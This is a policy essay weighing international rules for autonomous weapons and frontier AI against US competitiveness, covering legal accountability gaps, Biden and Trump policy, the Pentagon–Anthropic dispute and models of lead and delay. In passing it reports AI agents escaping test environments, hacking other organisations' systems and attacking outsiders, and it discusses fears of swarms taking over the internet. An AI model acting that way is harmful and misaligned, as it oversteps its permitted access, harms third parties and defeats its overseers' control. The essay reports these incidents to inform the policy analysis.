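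Autonomous weapons look more like a prisoner's dilemma than frontier AI does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes a defence minister whose best outcome is to build autonomous strike drones while a rival limits its own. The scenario is only an illustration, but its ranking of outcomes is plausible, because when a drone picks the wrong target, the victims are mostly on the other side. A frontier model that escaped control could hurt its developer's own country as much as any other. If governments fear that enough, assurance that rivals will also show restraint might be sufficient for frontier AI. Restraint in weapons probably also needs penalties or a credible threat that rivals will drop their own restraint.

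An ally such as Canada has little chance of winning the AI race itself. It would suffer in a disaster but would gain from an American lead only what Washington chose to share. It may therefore want rules even when the United States has reason to race.

### Premise 4: Existing law leaves gaps over who answers for a machine's error

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a bus full of civilians because its software misidentified the bus as a military vehicle. War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, so a commander who launched the weapon carefully and in good faith has probably not committed one. Commanders can also be held responsible for crimes by their subordinates, but that rule does not cover the weapon's error, because a machine cannot commit a crime. The programmer may have written the code years earlier for another kind of battlefield. Victims abroad would find it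 hard to sue the manufacturer, and in the United States a company that built a weapon to government specifications has a strong defence against claims over its design.

The state is still responsible when its armed forces violate humanitarian law, but it can argue that a reasonable mistake made after proper precautions was not a violation. Everyone involved may then have taken care, and the victims' families may have no legal claim against anyone.

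Responsibility can be unclear even when people make the final decision. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after the system classified the jet as an incoming missile. The British inquiry listed several contributing factors, including the system's classification criteria, the battery crew's training and a probable fault in the jet's identification equipment. No single factor explains the deaths, and different people were responsible for each.

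Critics of the premise reply that the law treats human error the same way. A soldier who reasonably mistakes a bus for a troop carrier commits no crime either, and Washington holds that existing law is adequate for machines too. This is a good reply to the slogan that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. But investigators can ask a soldier what he saw, and they can reconstruct a machine's error only if somebody kept the right records. A software fault may also be present in every copy of the weapon, whereas a soldier's mistake usually ends with one incident. As the previous section described, the Geneva text no longer explicitly requires that responsible people be able to trace and explain a weapon's effects.

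The gap is therefore real but narrower than campaigners suggest. Governments could close much of it without banning autonomous weapons, by naming a person responsible for each use of a weapon, keeping records, investigating errors and compensating victims. An international rule would still add to national ones, because victims often live in a different country from the attacker, who has the evidence.

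The same problem is less severe for frontier AI, since courts can order a company to pay damages in peacetime. A more likely problem is that outsiders never hear of an error. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a UK parliamentary committee asked the government what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient. These were questions rather than findings, but a government that cannot readily answer them would struggle to respond to an incident abroad. Blame can be divided here too. If the July attack had succeeded, the software maintainer might have had a complaint against both the American company that trained the model and the British institute that ran it without safeguards.

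### Premise 5: Rules are easier to agree before a technology is in wide use

Armed forces have more to lose from a ban once they have bought a weapon, trained with it and planned around it. The usual example of an early ban is the one on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before any army depended on them. States banned anti-personnel landmines only in 1997, after decades of use, and the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

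An early ban can also fail. In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. By 1907, when the ban was up for renewal, flight looked more useful and several major powers declined. The early ban on blinding lasers may have lasted because the weapon never became very valuable. Few generals would say autonomous drones have so little value, so the laser ban is a doubtful guide to whether a ban on drones would last.

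Early rules may also rest on poor definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American policy organisation, criticised a proposed US framework for frontier AI for leaving "severe risk" undefined, although several legal duties depended on the term. It also pointed out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A treaty with the same faults would be harder to amend than a national law.

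Governments could first agree on rules that need no precise threshold, such as reporting incidents, keeping records and admitting outside testers. They could add limits on particular capabilities once they know how to measure them. This order matters because an international agreement could do harm if governments gave up working national rules in return for tests that did not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology warned of a similar problem with the American proposal, which could remove state laws before the federal system was able to replace them.

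The early period is ending for autonomous weapons, or has ended if the ICRC is right that they are already spreading. Frontier models are also in wide use, but AI research without human involvement is not. That is why civil society groups urged governments, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), to limit recursive self-improvement in particular. Time may be short. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow more than fivefold in a year.

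### What the premises establish together

The premises support international coordination more strongly than they support any particular treaty. Cross-border harm and unreliable control of AI systems are reasons to have guardrails, and the fear of losing ground to rivals is a reason to agree on those guardrails with them.

The case for binding rules is strongest for weapons. A country that uses a faulty weapon bears little of the harm, so self-interest restrains it less, and a voluntary declaration cannot give the victims' government a legal right to records or compensation. These reasons support binding duties to provide records and compensation, along with limits on where and how long a weapon may search for targets, but they do not show that states should ban every weapon that selects its own targets.

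For frontier AI, the premises support incident reporting, shared testing and inspection now, and binding limits on dangerous capabilities as governments learn to measure them. This may be enough if leaders fear losing control more than they value a lead. Otherwise, assurance will not restrain them. Only penalties could, but leaders who think the danger is small are the least likely to accept penalties. The premises also do not settle whether any of these rules would work without the United States.

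## What American technological leadership means

American officials usually object to international AI rules in the name of leadership. The White House's introduction to its 2025 strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Dominance could mean several things, and the plan's full text, archived online as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), combines four aims: American companies should build the most capable models, they should hold the largest share of the world market, other countries should adopt American standards, and the armed forces should use AI to keep their "global military preeminence". In practice, the military aim has led Washington to resist limits on how the armed forces may use AI.

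A guardrail that hinders one aim may not affect the others, or may even help them. So when an ally hears that a rule threatens American leadership, it needs to know which aim Washington means.

### Four aims and how to measure them

| Aim | What success would mean | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | An American company has the best general-purpose model | Months until a rival matches the best American results |
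| Largest market share | Most of the world's users, companies and governments rely on American chips and models | Share of revenue, users or computing power |
| Freedom of military use | American forces can build, buy and use AI without limits set by treaties, foreign governments or suppliers | Number and scope of such limits |
| Power to set standards | Others adopt American technical standards and rules of conduct | Number of states and companies that follow them |

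Epoch AI, an American research group, has estimated that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. A lag of that length matters more when progress is faster. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, the pace given in the previous section, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long. The estimate covers only models that outsiders can test. A lead in general ability also may not extend to a particular military use.

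In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could track, and China about 15%, though these clusters made up only a minority of the world's total. Allies share in this lead. The Action Plan credits "America and its close allies" with near-monopolies on many parts of chip manufacturing, and the most advanced chips require Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

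The official figures on market share measure users and investment, not market share. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three-quarters of them live outside the United States. He was in New Delhi to promote American exports. His figure shows that American AI has many foreign users, but calculating market share would also require a count of people who use Chinese models, and many people may use both. Share of revenue could also differ from share of users, because a free model can have many users and earn little. Kratsios also cited nearly $700 billion in planned 2026 spending on AI infrastructure by the four largest American AI companies, which measures investment rather than customers.

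No obvious statistic measures a military's freedom to use AI. The Action Plan tells the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare regularly how far American, competing and hostile security services have adopted AI. But an army that is free to use a technology may still be slow to adopt it, so adoption is not a reliable measure of freedom. No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, so apart from the general law of armed conflict, the United States currently has nearly all the legal freedom it wants.

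Standards can be technical, such as a common way for an AI agent to prove to a bank's website whom it is acting for, or they can be rules of conduct for governments. When a company's method becomes a technical standard, its products already comply, while its rivals must adapt theirs. Popular products sometimes set standards without any formal agreement. The Action Plan supports American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, partly because they could become global standards in business and research.

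### Voluntary norms under Biden

The Biden administration tried to set international rules for military AI. The Political Declaration it presented in The Hague in February 2023 condensed a decade of Pentagon policy into norms that any country could adopt, according to Breaking Defense's *'Not the right time'*. They included human control over all aspects of nuclear weapons and strict testing of military AI, even after a system had modified itself. If other armed forces adopted them, American practice would become the international standard and the Pentagon would have to change very little. Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "feeble". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, an American group, objected that any state, including the United States, could endorse it and then violate it with impunity.

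The same administration opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to start negotiations, because governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. American officials wanted the CCW's expert group to clarify existing law first. In May 2023 the United States and six partners, including Britain, Japan and Poland, proposed draft articles to do so. The group adopted neither these articles nor any competing proposal, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law.

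To protect the lead in models, Biden's officials relied heavily on export controls on advanced chips. Their last major step, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, proposed rules on worldwide access to computing power. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, described a backlash from allies and partners. Trump rescinded the framework, and Kratsios later complained that it had put partners such as India in "a supposed second tier".

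### Exports and sovereignty under Trump

The Action Plan of July 2025 gave much more weight to market share. It called for exports of the "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The White House argued that countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals. An accompanying executive order required the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days. Companies would propose packages, and the government would select some and help finance them with loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

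Membership of the alliance has conditions. Under the text that AGORA archived, the United States would encourage allies to adopt its export controls and not to sell adversaries goods that American companies may not sell them. If allies sell such goods anyway, the United States should respond with secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology.

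*Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, objected that the plan treats other countries as a market that either the United States or China will supply, and offers little to attract allies. This is a little harsh, since cheap finance is worth having. In New Delhi, Kratsios also announced a National Champions Initiative to fit partner countries' own AI companies into the American stack. But neither the finance nor the initiative gives allies a say in the export controls they are supposed to copy.

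While pursuing this export drive, the administration refused to accept international authority over AI. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. A month later, in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the United States told a General Assembly committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive". The statement discussed military AI but did not mention autonomous weapons by name.

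Kratsios argued more fully in New Delhi that AI governance must be local, because it has to serve the needs of particular people. In his view, policy focused on safety and speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He did favour rules for particular uses and sectors. His argument about local needs is plausible for AI in schools or hospitals, where countries can reasonably want different things, but much weaker for cyberattacks that cross borders.

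The United States signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, along with every other G7 member and China, although it had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called the signature noteworthy. Washington rejects "global governance" but is evidently willing to sign texts that give no international body any power.

### The June 2026 executive order

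Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI when he returned to office, and took more than 16 months to issue a full one of his own. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May 2026, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

The order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, deals mainly with hacking. It works in three steps:

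1. Officials develop a classified test of the cyber abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can prepare their defences.

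Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models. The May draft would have allowed 90 days of access, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials had wanted 14. If each day of access delayed a release by a day, 90 days would take up about two-fifths of a seven-month lead over China, and 30 days about a seventh. The loss would probably be smaller, because a developer can keep working on its next model while officials test the current one.

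The June order is a weak guardrail. It gives the government early warning of a dangerous model but no power to stop its release. Ten days after Trump signed the order, however, the Commerce Department used a separate power, export law, to require licences for two Anthropic models, which took them offline worldwide.

### What changed between the administrations

Trump's officials promoted exports more actively than Biden's and dropped the global chip framework, but they kept export controls on China. They also abandoned Biden's attempt to build shared norms and were generally suspicious of international bodies. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that Kratsios dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", although other countries had repeatedly raised it.

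US policy on autonomous weapons hardly changed between Biden's administration and Trump's second. Both opposed a binding treaty, as Trump's first administration had, and preferred voluntary guidance based on existing law. Biden's officials objected to the timing and narrow scope of a treaty, and suggested that the expert group could "responsibly develop" one after laying the groundwork. Trump's officials also objected in principle that international control of AI infringes national sovereignty. More groundwork would not answer that objection, so an ally that hoped in 2023 to win US support by improving the text has less reason to hope now.

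### Trump's statements from September to November 2026

Trump's tone changed several times in the autumn. On 13 September he warned against slowing AI down but did not oppose some guardrails, according to *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. The next day he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

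According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Altman wrote that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness and that companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Trump soon responded that China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI.

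Two weeks later Trump announced an accord with AI company leaders that would include internal and external reviews of the technology (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On 4 October he created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said the group would consult religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). He wanted the task force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

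In November Trump told the American network CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", but added that regulation must not push the United States into "a deep second position" behind China. He claimed that AI companies in China face no comparable limits (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). This is wrong, because Chinese regulators have required security assessments and registration for many public AI services since 2023, although these rules are largely about political content.

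On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He continued, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Days earlier, his officials had tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote access to American chips (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)).

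His policy changed less than his language did. The guardrails he accepted that autumn were a task force that answers to him and reviews agreed with companies. He did not endorse a treaty or any other international rule in these statements, and Reuters found it unclear how far his openness to safeguards went. Allies have some reason to think he might sign a voluntary text, particularly after New Delhi, but little reason to expect him to sign a binding one.

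### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In a dispute over Anthropic's Claude models, the military's freedom to use AI conflicted with the aim of having the most capable AI. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon but wanted to exclude the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and in March 2026 it labelled the company a supply chain risk (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with it. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

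The Pentagon had a serious argument that a company's terms of use are a poor place to decide what an army may do, since nobody elected Anthropic's managers. A commander also needs to know before an operation that the software will work. The United States opposes a treaty partly so that it can make its own decisions about autonomous weapons, and its opposition would achieve little if a supplier could make those decisions by contract.

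But the Pentagon's response kept its own forces and contractors from using some of the best American models. A few months later, Rasser counted two of Anthropic's models among the country's most capable. A lead over China in models gives no military advantage if the armed forces refuse to use the leading ones. The loss would be small if other American companies offered equally good models without such limits, and larger if Anthropic was ahead in something the Pentagon needed, such as cyber defence.

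Anthropic also argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In the British AI Security Institute's July test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a hacking exercise. This gives the argument some support, although hacking is a different task from choosing targets. If Anthropic was right, the Pentagon gave up a capable supplier to keep the freedom to use AI in fully autonomous weapons, which it could not yet do safely.

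The dispute was partly personal. A senior Pentagon official called Amodei "a liar" on social media, and Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect that animosity influenced how the government treated the company. The case is therefore uncertain evidence of how Washington would treat another supplier, or an ally, that asked for similar limits.

### Where the aims conflict

Export controls can protect the American lead in AI models but reduce American chipmakers' market share. Suppose foreign companies want to build 100 data centres with American chips, and five of them would secretly rent their computing power to Chinese developers. If American officials could identify the five, refusing them licences would cost 5% of sales. If they could not, they might have to check every buyer, which would be slow. If ten honest buyers then lost patience and chose Chinese chips, the United States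 would lose 15% of its sales, and Chinese chipmakers would gain ten customers whose money would help pay for better chips. The controls would still slow Chinese AI by depriving it of five data centres. There is no agreed way to weigh months of lead against lost customers, so officials have to make a political choice, and the two administrations chose differently.

Open-weight models create a similar problem. A free American model can win users and set standards around the world, but Chinese developers can download it too. If American companies publish only their second-best models, they protect their lead, but a Chinese company could release a better free model.

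It is hard to set standards without taking part in the bodies that write them. The Action Plan told officials to use the American position in international bodies to promote American approaches and counter Chinese influence. CSIS, however, interpreted Kratsios's UN remarks as a wish to minimise the role of those bodies, and noted that China's leaders regard UN governance as a chance to weaken American leadership. Successful products often matter more than committees for technical standards, as Washington could argue, but this is less true of rules for weapons, because armed forces can buy a drone without adopting the seller's legal norms.

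Guardrails also affect the aims differently. A limit on how long a munition may search for targets restricts freedom of military use but would hardly affect sales of civilian AI. Testing models before release could shorten the American lead by some weeks but make foreign customers more willing to buy. Kratsios named lack of trust as one of the two main obstacles to AI adoption in the United States, and said frameworks to protect the public were necessary to overcome it. The Action Plan accepts that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence, and proposes government research to make AI systems easier to understand and control.

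## The case that guardrails weaken national competitiveness

The case against binding rules for AI rests on six claims. Binding rules restrain the countries that obey them and leave rivals free. They slow development, and a country that loses time loses military and economic advantage. The country gains little in return, because existing law already covers the real harms. Autonomy can also spare civilians, so restricting it may lead to more deaths. Finally, voluntary rules can adapt faster than treaties.

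If all this is true, a treaty would weaken the United States and its allies without protecting anyone. American officials have made the legal and humanitarian points mainly about weapons, in papers for the CCW, including the working paper of 4 November 2026. The debate about lost time mostly concerns frontier AI.

### Binding rules and rivals who ignore them

In 2023, American officials told Breaking Defense they feared that an army that followed a treaty could face an enemy that had never joined it, or one that had joined and cheated.

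China's position gives this fear some support. In 2018 Chinese diplomats called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They also defined these weapons narrowly, as systems that strike indiscriminately, have no human oversight and cannot be shut off. Few commanders would want a weapon without an off switch, and adding one would take it outside this definition. China could therefore join a protocol built on its own definition and give up almost nothing. In a working paper for the CCW parties' November 2025 meeting, China (2025) called the convention a "crucial platform" for discussing the subject, but a government can support the forum and still refuse limits on targets, area and duration.

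Cheating would also be hard to detect. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone selects its own targets depends on its software. An army could show inspectors a drone that waits for a pilot's approval, then remove that step with an update the next day. Attack logs would help investigators, but the army that carried out the attack holds them and may have reason to alter them.

The same reasoning would count against the existing law of war, which binds American forces even when their enemies ignore it. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the CCW's expert group, explains why such law need not be a handicap. Indiscriminate and excessive force is contrary to sound military doctrine anyway, the paper says, because it wastes scarce resources. A duty to test weapons realistically would similarly be a small burden on a competent army, whatever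 its rivals did.

Other rules would put an army that followed them at a greater disadvantage. If a treaty required commanders to be able to recall a munition throughout its flight, an enemy could jam the radio link and force them to abort while its own munitions kept searching. The fear of one-sided restraint is therefore reasonable for some limits on weapons, but poorly founded for testing and record-keeping, which an army has its own reasons to accept.

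Some checks may be easier for frontier AI, because the largest training runs need huge data centres. Inspectors would still need access to Chinese sites, and they could not tell from the number of chips in a building how carefully a company tests its models.

### What safety rules cost developers

There is little direct evidence on what AI safety rules cost developers. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, roughly estimates the cost of laws such as California's SB 53, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies and report serious dangers. It puts the annual budgets of two non-profit testers, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for a company to do similar work itself. That is at most a thousandth of its estimate for the cost of GPT-6, $25 billion to $75 billion.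 People at AI companies suggested that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. Outside audits and chip tracking might add another 1%.

The article puts American computing power at ten times China's and equates this lead with one to two years of progress. A 2% rise in costs would cut the ratio to about 9.8. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the United States would lose three to six days. The article also cites a projection that selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage to about twofold. By the same calculation, a drop from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months.

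These are informal estimates by a supporter of AI safety rules, partly based on private conversations. There is better evidence on how rules affect ordinary businesses. After the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, economists led by Rebecca Janssen found that it had driven about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the arrival of new ones. But that law applied to small developers as well as large ones. Astral Codex Ten expresses concern about AI rules of this kind, such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which as passed required schools, hospitals and businesses to check their AI systems for discrimination every year. The losses among small European app makers are a good reason to worry about such laws, but they are weak evidence about the effects of requiring tests from a handful of very rich companies.

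For those companies, delay probably matters more than money. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The delay was between a few days and two months, so one month is a reasonable estimate. Because OpenAI chose to delay, the case shows how long a company's own safety standards can hold up a release, but it doesn't show how much delay a law would add.

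Carelessness also causes delays. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimated that failed training runs, forced pauses and this cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Over the summer, the company's agents had escaped from their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. A one-month test saves time on average if it has more than a one-in-three chance of preventing a three-month pause.

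### When a lead survives a delay

Suppose a country's best model is *L* months ahead of its rival's, and a safety requirement delays each release by *d* months. Epoch AI's estimate of the average American lead over China gives *L* = 7, and OpenAI's delay gives *d* = 1.

If developers can work on the next model while they test the current one, every release comes a month late, but the delays do not add up. A seven-month lead falls to six months and stays there. Developers keep some lead as long as the delay is shorter than their original lead.

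If developers cannot start the next model until the current one passes, each release reduces their initial lead *L* by the delay *d*, leaving *L* − *nd* after *n* releases. A company that would have released a model every four months now releases one every five and loses its lead at the seventh release, almost three years later. With a three-month delay, the rival would be ahead by the third release.

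The result changes if the rival can copy the leader's models. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic has blamed unauthorised distillation for a rapidly closing gap. Let *d* be the number of months the rule delays the leader's release, *h* the number the rival would lag without copying, and *c* the number it needs to copy a model after release. Counting from the date the leader would have released without the rule, the rival catches up after *h* months alone or *d* + *c* months by copying, whichever is sooner. The leader releases after *d* months, so its lead is the smaller of *h* − *d* and *c*.

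Two rivals can both be seven months behind the leader for different reasons. If the first develops its models independently, each month the leader delays brings it a month closer. The second copies the leader's models within seven months of release but would need 15 months to match them alone. The leader can delay a release by up to eight months and stay seven months ahead of this second rival, which has to wait for the release before it can copy. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. *America First*, an online essay, similarly suggests that slowing American companies would slow open models elsewhere, but calls this speculation.

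Theft is different because a thief does not have to wait for a release. If spies stole a finished model at the start of a three-month test and needed two months to put it to use, their government would have it running a month before the developer released it. Parrack warns that American companies are not on course to protect themselves against state spies, and thinks a slower pace would give them time to do so.

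If the rival accepts and obeys the same rule, both sides release *d* months later and the lead stays at *L*. If the rival agrees to the rule but breaks it, the leader loses as much of its lead as if it had adopted the rule alone.

| Situation, starting from a seven-month lead | Lead with a one-month delay | Lead with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delays do not add up | 6 months | 4 months |
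| Delays accumulate, after three releases | 4 months | Rival leads by 2 months |
| Rival copies in 7 months and would need 15 alone | 7 months | 7 months |
| Rival obeys the same rule | 7 months | 7 months |

The results depend heavily on the starting lead, which Parrack puts at only a few months. If the lead is three months and each release adds a one-month delay, three releases use it up. But one company's delay need not reduce the national lead. While OpenAI held back its model, other American companies could still release theirs. A rule that delayed every company would remove that protection.

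### What lost time is worth

A shorter lead matters only if the lead brings some advantage. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI because the countries that lead can shape its rules and norms. The company also expects computing power to be decisive, and wants the United States to stop helping China catch up.

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that nobody has shown how a marginal lead in models becomes military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter as well. If an army takes two years to put a new model into service, a one-month delay in the model's release means it waits 25 months instead of 24. The Astral Codex Ten article describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models a year or two behind the best and putting them into factories,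 robots and drones sooner. If the strategy works, the United States could keep its lead in models and still lose the advantage it wanted from them.

Parrack thinks the more important American advantage is computing power, which is about nine times China's. Even with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. A leading American company may have 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast, because each added machine helps less than the last. On that estimate, the company could work at a little over half speed and still match its counterpart's progress. The estimate is rough, and the advantage would shrink if export controls failed or if China pooled its computing power in one project.

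One serious reply to these doubts is that a small lead could grow if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Seven months might then separate models with very different abilities, and a country that was behind could be vulnerable to network attacks it did not understand. But developers are also most likely to lose control of their own systems under these conditions. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of strength.

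### The developers' proposal for a slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of leading American developers themselves called for slower development. Their employees had issued an open letter on pacing in August, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He was concerned because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task, including Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

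Amodei did not propose to halt training. The essay set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
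3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety research without giving up the American lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Washington would seek coordination with China and keep its export controls. Amodei therefore accepts that unrestrained rivals are dangerous and that the lead matters, but does not accept that safety rules require giving it up.

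Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI both responded favourably, but critics attacked the proposal from opposite directions. The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sums up one complaint. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, so Johnson's objection did little to answer him.

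In *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), the Chinese state-run Global Times accused the American companies of trying to preserve their market dominance while they continued to expand. The American critic Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), also pointed to commercial interests, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but doubted that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

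A slowdown could help a company that is already ahead. This is a good reason for governments, not companies, to set the limits, but it does not show that the limits would make the United States lose its lead. The practical obstacles may be more serious. Martin thought competing incentives in the industry could make a slowdown unlikely (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). Experts also told Forlini that the two presidents would probably not agree to one (*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). The White House did set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but the hotline, though useful, does not slow AI development.

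### Whether existing law covers the harms

The United States argues on legal grounds that a new treaty would add burdens without adding protection. In a paper for the expert group, the United States (2019) relied on existing humanitarian law and described each state's internal testing and legal review of weapons as essential to applying it. According to Edwards, American officials added in the November 2026 paper that nobody had shown that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, that they cause excessive injury, or that new bans are needed.

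This last point is a stronger argument against a ban than against regulation. A weapon that is not inherently indiscriminate can still be dangerous if used carelessly. The CCW's existing protocols on landmines and incendiary weapons restrict the use of these weapons without banning them altogether.

Austria answered the American argument directly in the expert group, during a dispute over a term that the United States thought went beyond existing law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, recorded the exchange. Austria said that new technology poses new challenges and can require new concepts. It said that developing the law this way is states' job, and that they had done so before, for example with cluster munitions.

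The American position is also weak because it relies on internal reviews. States usually keep these reviews secret, and some have few engineers who could test a complex targeting system. A shared testing standard would help without changing which attacks are lawful.

The legal argument is also hard to reconcile with the fear of falling behind. If existing law already requires everything a treaty would, the treaty should hardly slow a country that obeys the law. If the treaty would slow it, existing law must leave something out. American officials could reply that vague new terms cause problems of their own, since commanders might hold back a lawful weapon while lawyers argued about its "predictability". That is a fair objection to a badly drafted treaty, but it does not apply to clear duties, such as keeping a record of each attack.

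### Autonomy and civilian casualties

Some kinds of autonomy clearly can protect civilians. In the 2018 paper, American officials identified five kinds of benefit. Their examples cover much more than autonomous weapons:

| Claimed benefit | An example from the paper | What chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions that make themselves harmless | Anti-aircraft rounds that destroy themselves after missing | The gun's crew or its fire-control system |
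| Better awareness of civilians | AI that searches surveillance video | A person |
| Better forecasts of damage | Software that estimates harm around a target | A person |
| More accurate attacks | A small guided bomb that can search for and rank targets | Possibly the weapon |
| Less need to fire back in haste | A gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells | The weapon, but its targets are projectiles |

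The video and damage software are decision-support systems, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not affect them. The gun works much like the ship's gun discussed earlier, which all the competing formulas for human control allow in ordinary use. New limits would put only some of the examples in the accuracy category at real risk.

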